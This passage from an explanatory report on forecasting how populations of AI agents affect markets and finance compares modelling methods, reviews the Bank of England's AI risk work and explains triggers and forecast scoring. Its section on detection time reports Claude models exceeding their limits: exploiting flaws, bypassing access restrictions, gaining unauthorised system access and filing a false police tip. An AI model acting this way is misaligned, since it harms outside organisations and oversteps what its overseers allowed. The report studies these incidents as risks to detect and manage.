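None of these experiments or games tested whether people can predict what a large population of AI agents will do. The best evidence comes from Green's experiments and concerns small numbers of people with much at stake. In the marketplace, the operator, the regulator, the model provider and perhaps a few large sellers fit that description. To predict whether the provider will agree to report how much its model is used, the operator could have ten groups act out the negotiation and take the most common result as its forecast. It should list the possible outcomes beforehand and allow for one that isn't on the list.

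People are much less suited to playing the agents. At an 80% share, agents make 800,000 decisions a day. A person making one decision a minute for eight hours would make 480, so one day of trading would take nearly 1,700 players. War games avoid this by having one player make a general choice for a whole group. But in a game with three-month moves, that choice replaces about 2,160 hourly price changes by each seller. The fall below cost in the simulated price war took 41 hours, so it could begin and end within one move without any player noticing.

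If one person sets the strategy for 10,000 agents, the agents' behaviour is also perfectly correlated by design. Using ten people instead would introduce variation, but it would reflect differences between people rather than between AI models.

The players at Newport had a related problem, because they played the enemy with their own common sense. The two Amazon bots priced a textbook at $24 million, but a person playing a pricing agent would probably stop before that. The person might also get bored, embarrassed or worried about blame, while an agent might keep following its instructions.

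Unlike the Naval War College, the operator can put the opponent itself into the game. People can play the parties that will be people, while a simulation running the sellers' own AI models determines what the agents do between moves. Nobody then has to guess what an agent would do, but the game is only as reliable as the simulation.

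## Choosing and combining the methods

A war game in which people play the regulator while real AI models trade between moves combines two methods, because neither alone could represent both the regulator and the trading well. Most deployments raise several kinds of question, so an operator has to decide which methods are worth paying for and in what order to use them.

| | System dynamics | Cross-impact analysis | Agent-based simulation | War game with a red team |
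|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question answered** | How will a quantity change over months or years? | Which events make each other more likely? | What will many individual choices add up to? | How could an opponent get round the plan? |
| **Data needed** | Delays, rates and starting levels | Experts' probabilities or scores | Actors' rules or their AI models, and who can see or deal with whom | Roles, aims, private information and an adjudicator |
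| **Cost** | Low: a small model fits in a spreadsheet | Experts' time: over 12 hours each for 20 events | Low with programmed rules. With language models, about $17,500 for one run of 1,000 sellers over two years | Several people's time for at least a few hours per game |
| **Kind of output** | Curves over time and a ranking of policies | Revised probabilities, or sets of conditions that support one another | A range of results from many runs | Moves, loopholes and players' reasons |
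| **Strongest evidence** | It explained why orders swing in the beer game | Its checks expose contradictory judgments, but nobody has shown that its forecasts are accurate | The Austrian model's forecasts competed with those of standard models | Role-players picked the real outcome of conflicts 62% of the time, compared with 31% for students using judgment alone |
| **Characteristic blind spot** | Sudden bursts, and differences between individuals | Events missing from the list | Moves missing from the program, or actors that behave unlike the real ones | How likely a move is, and anything too fast for the length of a turn |

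The evidence for a method doesn't always apply to the use an operator has in mind. For example, the role-players chose from a list of outcomes, but a red team has to find outcomes that no one has listed.

### Matching the method to the question

The operator can choose by working through five steps.

1. Write down the decision and a result that would change it. If no result would, don't run the exercise.
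2. If a problem could build up faster than people can respond, use system dynamics. A long delay between noticing a problem and fixing it is a good sign that this method will help.
3. If the outcome depends on several uncertain events that could make each other more or less likely, use cross-impact analysis.
4. If the outcome depends on who meets whom, or on differences between actors, use an agent-based simulation. Programmed rules suit behaviour that the operator has already observed many times, and language models suit agents that run on them.
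5. If someone would gain by defeating the plan, hold a war game with a red team.

A method whose time step is too long can miss an effect completely. The simulated price war pushed prices below cost in 41 hours, so a system dynamics model with monthly steps would not show it unfolding.

Several of these conditions usually apply at once, so it makes sense to start with the cheapest method, because its result may settle the decision. The operator can also work out the most that any forecast could be worth. Suppose that limiting AI agents to 20% of decisions would cost the marketplace $400,000 in lost fees and would certainly prevent a price collapse. Without the limit, there is a 30% chance of a collapse that costs $2 million, for an expected loss of $600,000. On these figures, the operator should impose the limit.

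An operator that knew the future would impose the limit only when a collapse was coming, at an average cost of 0.3 × $400,000 = $120,000. Perfect foresight would therefore save $280,000, and a real forecast is worth less. At $17,500 a run, 16 runs of the language-model simulation would cost $280,000. The 300 runs needed to be fairly sure of seeing a one-in-100 disaster would cost almost 20 times as much, so this operator should use programmed rules for most runs and language models for a few.

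### One sequence for the marketplace

The results of one method can also inform another. The order below suits the marketplace because each step narrows what the next, usually more detailed step has to cover.

The operator begins with the cross-impact analysis, in which the chance of a price collapse was 45% if one family of AI models ran more than half of the agents and 7.5% otherwise. The modellers therefore simulate a market where most sellers use the same family.

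In the agent-based simulation, the modellers give that family a faulty update. Suppose a typical run produces 20,000 wrong prices within two days. This number goes into the system dynamics model of the review backlog, in which errors had arrived at a steady rate. Under the 20% limit, the projected backlog at month 24 had been about 26,000, and the team could review about 195 cases a day. Reviewing the burst alone would take the whole team more than 100 days. If managers regarded it as a one-off and hired nobody extra, the backlog at month 24 would be about 46,000.

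Hiring can't solve this, because recruits take six months to arrive and the burst takes two days. So the operator adds an automatic pause to its plan, and the red team attacks the new version. In the war game described earlier, sellers got around the limit with the price-suggestion tool, and AI ended up setting half of all prices.

That result goes back into the earlier models. If half of the marketplace's million daily decisions are about prices and half are about purchases, AI's true share of decisions is (50% + 20%)/2 = 35%. Wrong decisions arrive at 350 a day, while the operator hires for the 200 it knows about. Even after the team reaches 200 reviews a day, the backlog grows by 4,500 cases a month for as long as sellers keep using the tool. The 20% limit no longer cuts the backlog by almost 80%, which had been one of the main arguments for it. The cross-impact panel also needs to reconsider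 how likely one model family is to dominate, because the hidden tool runs on a model too.

An error in one step of this chain carries into the next. If each of the four steps had an 80% chance of being roughly right and the steps were independent, the chance that all four were roughly right would be 0.8⁴, or 41%. Analysts should therefore pass on a range instead of a single number. If the simulation produced anything from 5,000 to 60,000 wrong prices, analysts should run the backlog model with both figures. If both lead to the same decision, the estimate doesn't need to be more precise.

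### When every method shares a mistake

Four methods may agree only because they all rest on the same wrong assumption. Every calculation about the marketplace so far uses a fixed total of one million decisions a day, with agents taking over a larger share. But agents can reprice every hour, while many people reprice once a week. If the switch to agents raised the total to five million a day, an 80% share would produce 4,000 wrong decisions a day instead of 800.

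None of the methods would necessarily reveal this error. The review model takes the total as an input, the cross-impact experts read it in their briefing, and the war game's adjudicator uses it to work out what happens. If the simulation's builders set the number of price changes to match the same total, that number will be wrong too.

The formula for correlated errors applies to methods as well as agents. Averaging estimates from four equally good methods halves the typical error if their errors are independent, but reduces it by only 8% if the correlation between their errors is 0.8. In the second case, the three extra methods add very little accuracy, although the operator may feel much more confident.

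The operator can reduce this danger by listing the assumptions behind each method, along with their sources. Any assumption that appears in all four lists needs a separate check, ideally against real records. If there are no records, the analysts can reverse the assumption and see whether the decision changes. Letting the red team plan its attack before it sees the models' results also helps, because a team that has read a confident forecast may not question its premises.

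### The Bank of England's programme

The Bank of England has one of the most developed public programmes for anticipating how AI agents might affect a whole system. In April 2025 its Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for risks to the entire financial system, set out four concerns about AI: its use in banks' and insurers' main decisions, its use in financial markets, firms' dependence on AI providers, and cyberattacks.

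The House of Commons Treasury Committee thought the authorities were moving too slowly. Its report of 20 January 2026, listed on UK Parliament's *AI in financial services* (2025), described the Bank as taking a "wait and see" approach. The report recommended that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, run AI-specific stress tests. A stress test examines how firms or markets would cope with a severe but plausible shock.

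Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge in a letter dated 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The letter lists years of work, including a 2022 discussion paper, 2023 rules for managing model risk, regular surveys of firms, and a group of outside experts. Much of this is monitoring and guidance, and an organisation could do both while taking a wait-and-see approach.

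Breeden's answer about stress testing was stronger. The Bank was using scenario analysis to explore how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and financial markets, and was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. It was also working with authorities in other countries on simulations of "herding", in which trading agents make the same move at the same time and deepen a crisis. This was real preparation, but not yet the AI-specific test of market shocks that the committee had asked for.

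The Bank had a reason not to treat agents as an immediate emergency, since the FPC had found that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, though it warned that this could change rapidly. But by the logic of Collingridge's dilemma, the same finding supports the Treasury Committee's wish for early tests. *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, responded that the Bank was "grasping the nettle" to some extent. She was more critical of the Treasury, which had not yet used its powers to bring major AI and cloud companies under financial regulators' oversight.

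#### Trading agents

People at the Bank were already discussing the worry about herding. Hall (2024), an external member of the FPC, worked through it as a thought experiment in the speech *Monsters in the deep?* If an AI trader outperforms people, investors give it more money and its human rivals leave. Once developers agree on the best design, there is little financial reason to fund a different one. The market becomes more efficient in ordinary times but less able to absorb a shock.

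Hall compared this with the 1990s, when banks and hedge funds copied the mathematical methods of Long-Term Capital Management, a fund whose founders included Nobel prize winners. The fund almost collapsed in 1998 after financial crises in Asia and Russia, and the US Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue. The example shows that people can herd without AI. Hall also accepted that a market of AI traders might be just as diverse as one of people, so the question needs an experiment.

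BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) announced a simulated financial market built by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The experiment began in June 2026. Some of its portfolio managers will follow programmed rules and others will run on language models. Running both under controlled conditions should help researchers find the cause of any herding. If both kinds of manager herd, the market's design or shared information is a likely cause, but if only those running on language models do, the models are a likely cause. The project will also study which conditions make correlated decisions more or less common. BIS has promised a proof of concept and a report.

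Later that month, Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum, that the results could help authorities decide whether agents' goals should include public policy aims, or whether markets need new kill switches that limit or stop trading everywhere when faulty models cause a crash. Breeden said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. A central bank could eventually use AI to run a "digital twin" of the financial system, a detailed simulation of how its participants interact.

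The European Central Bank (ECB) has also described experiments by Anand and colleagues (2025) in which AI agents decide whether to withdraw money from an investment fund. Withdrawals are a good subject for studying interaction because an investor may withdraw out of concern about the fund's assets or simply because others are withdrawing.

The Bank already has a method that resembles a war game, called a system-wide exploratory scenario. Financial firms work out how they would respond to an imaginary shock, then respond again as they learn what the others did. Robinson reported in *Geopolitical Threats See Greater Risks To Outlook* that the first such exercise, published in 2024, identified a risk of "a jump to illiquidity" in the market for sterling corporate bonds, meaning that these bonds could suddenly become very hard to trade after a large shock. Testing firms one at a time is less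 suited to finding this risk, because how easily one firm can sell depends on how many others are selling.

Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (October 2026) reported that turmoil caused by AI was one option for the Bank's next stress test. Its sources were unnamed, and one said the Bank had not decided. The current test, on private markets, includes a fall in the value of AI companies. That would cover the effects of investors losing faith in AI, but not those of AI agents doing the investing.

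#### Cyber risk

The Bank of England's published scenario analysis covers a different danger, AI's growing ability to find and exploit software flaws. The Bank's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* described three ways this might affect finance. The outcome depends on how much further the technology improves, how quickly malicious actors get access to it, and how quickly firms adapt.

In the best case, all three go well and the number of unfixed flaws stays broadly stable. In the middle case, large firms adapt, but an attack or a shutdown at a shared supplier disrupts many firms at once. In the worst case, attackers gain powerful models quickly, firms fall behind and unfixed flaws pile up.

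These unfixed flaws are a stock, like the marketplace's review backlog, and there is already evidence of how fast it can grow. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used one of its models to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and had reported 1,596 of them, about 7%, to the software's maintainers. Some of the others may not be real flaws, but someone has to check them. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate.

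Fixing flaws so quickly can cause outages even without an attack, because firms have less time to test their corrections and a faulty one can take down the systems it was meant to protect. Breeden cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted organisations in 2024. The direct effect of better AI is that firms find more flaws, and outages from hurried repairs are a second-order consequence. The Bank expects this risk to rise in all three scenarios.

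The Bank gave no probabilities for the scenarios, but a cross-impact analysis could add them. If each of the three factors had a 70% chance of going well and they were independent, all three would go well 34% of the time. They probably aren't independent. For example, rapid improvement in AI gives firms less time to adapt but gives defenders better tools. Experts would have to judge which effect is stronger.

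The scenarios also assume that malicious actors get hold of a capable model. In the Hugging Face break-in that same month, the agents themselves were the attackers, so a later set of scenarios could include one that starts this way.

Bailey (2026), the Bank's governor, wrote to the Treasury Committee in July that system-wide cyber tests would probably need to give more weight to disruption at many firms at once. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will include a scenario about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, in its 2027 operational resilience test. That test will look at how firms and the wider sector would respond to disruption and restore services. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

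#### What the Bank has done and published

By early December 2026, the main parts of the programme had reached different stages.

| Work | Stage | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Three scenarios for AI and cyber risk | Done | The analysis, in the July report |
| Industry simulation of disruption at a global cloud provider | Done in October 2026 | Business Quarter describes the subject but gives no results |
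| Scenario analysis of AI's effects on the economy and markets | Under way in April 2026 | Breeden's description of its purpose |
| Project Logos, on herding by trading agents | Under way | Its aims and basic design |
| Exercise on how authorities would coordinate during several AI-related incidents | Planned for December 2026 | Its purpose |
| Operational resilience test with a frontier AI scenario | Planned for 2027 | Its purpose |
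| System-wide exploratory scenario about AI | Under discussion in October 2026 | Press reports from unnamed sources |

The criticism that the Bank is taking a "wait and see" approach no longer fits its work on cyber risk, where it has published an analysis and committed to a test. The criticism is harder to dismiss for trading agents. The Bank has good research under way, but the 2027 test covers cyber incidents and disrupted services, so it won't show whether agents would all sell at once. A system-wide exercise using the results of Project Logos could test this. A simulation would supply the agents' trades, and human managers would decide when to override their agents.

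### Why finance is easier to model

Finance suits these methods better than most fields where people will use AI agents. Every trade has a price, so researchers can measure a disturbance within seconds and compare it with earlier ones. Investigators could reconstruct the Flash Crash because exchanges had recorded who traded, when and at what price. Modellers can also test a simulation against past crises before they add AI agents to it.

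Finance also has supervisors who can question firms, bring competitors together for an exercise and act on the results. Central banks have the necessary expertise. *Agent-based modeling at central banks* finds that agent-based models have become useful complements to their other tools, especially since the financial crisis of 2007–09.

A welfare office has far less data. Prices don't reflect the harm to wrongly labelled applicants who give up, so a modeller would first have to find those applicants. The invented marketplace falls in between. Its operator has detailed records of prices and orders but can't see what happens on rival sites or require their owners to join a war game.

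Even in finance, most records come from markets where people or simpler programs made the decisions. Breeden acknowledged that existing regulatory frameworks were not designed for autonomous agents. Trading records may also not show which AI model was behind each order, so regulators could ask firms to record the model and its version. They could then compare simulated herding with herding in real markets, and check whether accounts that look independent rely on the same model.

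## Setting triggers and scoring the predictions

The marketplace operator has several forecasts of what might go wrong, and it must decide how to respond if one starts to come true. A trigger is a measured level at which the operator slows, changes or stops the deployment. The operator should set that level before launch, because sellers who profit from their agents will resist it later.

Each trigger needs an indicator, a threshold, an owner who is responsible for acting, the action itself and a date for review. The marketplace might have these three:

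| Indicator | Threshold | Owner | Action | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average price in a product category | Falls 10% within a day | Duty manager | Pause all automated pricing in the category | After every pause |
| Share of agents that run on one family of AI models | 35% | Head of seller services | Stop registering agents from that family | Every three months |
| Unreviewed anomalies | More than the team can clear in ten days | Head of the review team | Stop registering new agents | Every month |

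The simulated price war would cross the first threshold after 11 hours, which is 30 hours before prices fell below cost. If it began on a Friday evening, it would cross the threshold early on Saturday morning, so either the duty manager has to be at work then or the pause has to be automatic.

A badly chosen indicator can improve while the system gets worse. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, argues that assessments of AI usually stop at the task, the model or the setting and so miss indirect effects. For example, self-driving cars' better fuel economy cuts their operating emissions by an average of 21%, but easier travel leads people to travel more. When manufacturing, extra driving and new infrastructure are included, a self-driving electric car may cause about 8% more emissions than one with a driver. Similarly, an operator that watched only its agents' error rate could miss a rise in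 the total number of errors.

### How early to act

A threshold has to allow for growth while the operator responds. If the indicator doubles every D months, and the operator needs L months to detect a problem and install a safeguard, then

trigger = dangerous level × 2^(−L/D).

The agents' share of decisions doubles every three months. If a safeguard takes six months to install, the share doubles twice in that time, so the operator has to start when the share is a quarter of the dangerous level. If detecting the problem takes another three months, the share doubles a third time, and the trigger has to be set at an eighth of that level.

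| Time to detect and install | Trigger as a fraction of the dangerous level | If danger begins at 80% | If danger begins at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1/2 | 40% | 20% |
| 6 months | 1/4 | 20% | 10% |
| 9 months | 1/8 | 10% | 5% |

Agents make 5% of decisions at launch. If danger began at 40% and the whole response took nine months, the operator would reach its trigger on the first day. If danger began at 20%, the operator would need to start responding before launch. The growth rate is also a guess. If the agents' share doubled every two months, it would double four and a half times in nine months, and the trigger for a danger level of 80% would fall from 10% to about 3.5%.

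The fraction also depends on the indicator. The share of purchases with an agent on both sides is the square of the agents' share of decisions, so it doubles in half the time, every six weeks. It reaches 64% when agents make 80% of decisions, but with a nine-month delay its trigger is 1%.

At that point almost nothing would have gone wrong. The main objection to early triggers is that they make an operator build safeguards it may never need, on very little evidence. The operator can reduce this burden by starting with a smaller step. At a share of 10%, for example, it could begin building the safeguard while agents keep spreading, and limit their growth only if the work falls behind schedule. It could also build the safeguard before launch and leave it switched off. Detection would then be the main delay, so the trigger could rise to half the dangerous level.

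### How long detection takes

Even a leading AI developer can take months to notice a serious problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. For instance, it exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

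In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July 2026, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip went to the site's spam and never reached detectives. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026).

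That was 81 days later, including the time taken to detect the tip and to report it. A problem that doubled every three months would have grown by 85% in that time. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. A trigger could have set that response in advance, but it would not have fired until someone found the tip.

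Another incident, from January, took even longer to find and came to light only in August. It is one of four cases covered in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given Claude access to the real internet. Anthropic found the other three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but missed this one because the scan left out some transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by a first pass, and found no other case as serious.

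A problem that doubled every three months would grow fivefold in seven months. Spot checks are little help with events this rare. Reading a random 1% of the transcripts would have given about a 4% chance (1 − 0.99⁴) of seeing any of the four incidents.

The marketplace operator can measure its detection time before launch. It could put wrong prices on dummy listings that nobody can buy from, without telling the review team, and record how long each error goes undetected.

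### The EU's code of practice

Developers of the most advanced models who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to something similar to triggers. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company to write scenarios for each systemic risk it identifies, model the risk with state-of-the-art methods, and estimate its probability and severity. The company can choose the modelling method and can give the estimate as a rating such as "moderate".

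For most risks, the company must also define measurable levels, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It must leave a safety margin for uncertainties such as how accurate similar assessments have been, which it can know only if it has scored them. If a risk is unacceptable or soon will be, the company must act before proceeding, by withdrawing the model or restricting access to it if necessary. It must also decide who is responsible for managing each risk.

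After release, the company must keep gathering information about the model's capabilities and effects. Suggested methods include incident reporting forms, user feedback and regular talks with the people affected. The company must also normally give independent evaluators free access. If its case for accepting the risks has weakened, for instance because people now use the model very differently, it must update its report to the EU's AI Office. For its most capable models, it usually has to update the report at least every six months. The agents' share in the marketplace could quadruple between two updates.

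CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter's minimum standard far above current industry practice. But the standard suits risks from a single model better than risks from agents interacting. It requires risk levels to be based on a model's capabilities and makes other measures optional, but the danger in a market may depend on how many agents are running. The chapter also places no duties on a marketplace operator whose sellers use the models, because it applies to the companies that supply them.

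Its deadlines for reporting serious incidents also don't encourage fast detection. They range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, but they are counted from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A company that took seven months to discover a serious security breach could still meet the five-day deadline for reporting it.

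### Staged deployment

As one safeguard, the EU chapter suggests expanding access gradually, based on monitoring results. The marketplace operator could let some sellers use agents first and compare them with sellers who can't yet. If it assigns sellers to the two groups at random, a large difference between the groups afterwards probably comes from the agents.

Comparing people who get a treatment with people who don't works well for most medicines, because one patient's pill rarely affects another patient. But sellers compete with each other. Suppose 100 sellers each sell 100 kettles a week, and the operator gives agents to half of them. Those with agents now sell 110 kettles each, and the others sell 90. The comparison shows a 22% advantage, but total sales haven't changed. If every seller had an agent, each might go back to selling 100.

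Spillovers between groups can also hide an effect. If agents cut their prices by 5% and the other sellers match them, the comparison will show no difference, although every price on the site has fallen.

To reduce this distortion, the operator can randomise whole markets instead of individual sellers. For example, it could allow agents in ten of 20 product categories, chosen at random, and compare those categories with the other ten. Kettles don't compete much with shoes, so fewer effects cross from one group to the other. For goods that people buy locally, it could randomise regions instead.

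Testing whole markets also avoids the weakness of a small pilot, where agents almost never interact with each other. If agents make 80% of decisions in a category with 5% of the site's activity, they make only 4% of all decisions. But in 64% of purchases in that category, both the buyer and the seller are agents.

The drawback is lower precision. Sellers in the same category face the same shocks, so they don't provide independent evidence. If there are N sellers, with m in each category, and the correlation between outcomes for sellers in the same category is ρ, they provide about as much information as

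N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent sellers. With 10,000 sellers in 20 categories and a correlation of 0.05, that is only about 385. The number of categories matters too. If the operator tested agents in three categories and compared them with three others, there would be a one in 20 chance that the three with agents did worst by luck alone.

Some effects will spread across the whole site anyway. If kettle prices collapse, buyers may lose trust in the site and stop buying shoes there too. Sales would then fall in both groups, so the comparison would understate the harm.

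Each stage of deployment should last longer than the operator takes to detect a problem. An operator that takes three months to detect a problem but expands every month will always be relying on evidence from a much smaller deployment.

### Circuit breakers

A quarterly review is too slow to catch a price war that takes 41 hours. Stock exchanges handle sudden falls with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically after a large price move. In the United States, trading in all shares normally stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The halt gives people time to check what is happening and find buyers, as the five-second pause in E-mini trading seems to have done during the Flash Crash.

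Critics argue that a circuit breaker can speed up the selling it is supposed to stop, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose shares have fallen 6% and trading will halt at 7%. An investor who planned to sell later in the day may sell now to avoid holding the shares through the halt. That sale pushes the price closer to the threshold, which gives other investors more reason to sell early.

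China's experience fits this argument. China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016 with thresholds of 5% and 7%, and it ended trading early on two of its first four days. Both times, the market fell from the first threshold to the second within minutes of reopening. Regulators suspended the system that week. In March 2020, US shares reached the 7% threshold on four days but never the next one, at 13%. The wider gap between the US thresholds may have helped, but the two markets differed in many other ways, and Chinese shares might have kept falling without a circuit breaker.

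AI agents could strengthen the magnet effect, because thousands of them might know the exact threshold and act on it within the same second. In the marketplace, buying agents might rush to order kettles just before a pause, when prices were lowest. The operator could make rushing less profitable by announcing that it will cancel any below-cost orders placed in the ten minutes before a pause. Keeping the threshold secret would probably work only until agents had seen a few pauses.

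A halt can also move the rush elsewhere, because traders who can't sell in one market may turn to a related one that is still open. The marketplace operator can't pause trading on rival sites, and in the war game its pause didn't cover every AI-set price on its own site.

### The Brier score

Triggers are based on forecasts, so the operator needs to find out how accurate its forecasts are. For events that either happen or don't, a common measure is the Brier score, the average of

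(forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Suppose analysts made three forecasts about the first six months:

| Event | Forecast | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in a major category stay below cost for a day | 0.2 | No | 0.04 |
| The review backlog passes 5,000 | 0.7 | Yes | 0.09 |
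| At least a tenth of small sellers leave | 0.1 | Yes | 0.81 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | **0.313** |

Two of the three forecasts were on the right side of 0.5, but always saying 0.5 would have given a better score, 0.25. The third forecast caused 86% of the total error. If the analysts had said 0.3 instead of 0.1 for that forecast, their score would have been 0.207.

The Brier score penalises confident mistakes heavily, but it doesn't reward forecasters for being vague. If a forecaster believes that the probability is p but reports f, the expected score is

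p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f².

The derivative with respect to f is 2(f − p), so the expected score is lowest when f = p. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting what they believe.

Three forecasts are far too few to judge anyone by. Even if 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 had been exactly the right probabilities and the events were independent, there would have been a 15% chance of a score this bad or worse. Always forecasting 0.5 is also too easy to beat when events are rare. If a certain failure happens in 10% of months, always forecasting 0.1 gives an average score of 0.09. The operator should collect dozens of forecasts from each method and compare them with always forecasting the usual frequency of the same events.

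### Recording surprises

The Brier score covers only events that someone thought to ask about, so analysts could score well on 50 questions and still miss the most important event of the year. The operator should also log every event that noticeably changed one of its measured outcomes, and check whether each one appeared on any dated list from the Futures Wheel, the models or the war games. The surprise rate is the share of these events that were on no list, so three out of 12 in a year would be 25%.

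Someone who didn't help write the lists should do the matching, because those who did may be tempted to count a vague entry such as "agents behave unexpectedly" as a correct prediction. An entry should count only if it specifies who would respond and to what.

The operator can then investigate why each surprise was missing from the list. Analysts may have drawn the system boundary too narrowly, or deleted the entry while pruning. An entry doesn't have to be very specific to be useful. Few people would have predicted that an AI agent would offer the police information about a murder, but the entry "an agent submits false information to an outside organisation" would have justified a safeguard.

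### Harms that a warning prevents

As with war games, a successful warning can look like a false alarm, and the Brier score would penalise it. Suppose analysts forecast an 80% chance of a price collapse in one category, the operator limits agents there, and prices hold. The forecast would have a squared error of 0.64, although the warning may have prevented the collapse.

But the operator can't count the warning as a success either, because prices might have held without the limit. The analysts should have given two forecasts, such as 0.8 without the limit and 0.1 with it. The operator could then have scored the second, which would have had a squared error of 0.01, and recorded the first as untested.

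But analysts could then exaggerate any warning likely to lead to action, knowing that nobody would test it. If the operator can tolerate a few collapses, it can test such a warning by imposing the limit in a random half of the threatened categories. If prices then collapsed in six of the ten categories without the limit and one of the ten with it, the warning would have been justified, although 80% might have been a little high. When a collapse would do too much damage to allow this, the operator has to rely on weaker evidence, such as how close prices came to cost before the limit took effect.

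Acting on a warning can be right even if it proves to be a real false alarm. In the earlier example, the limit costs $400,000 and a collapse costs $2 million, so the limit is worth imposing whenever the chance of a collapse is above 20%. At a 25% chance, three out of four warnings would be false alarms, but the operator would still save money on average by acting on all of them.
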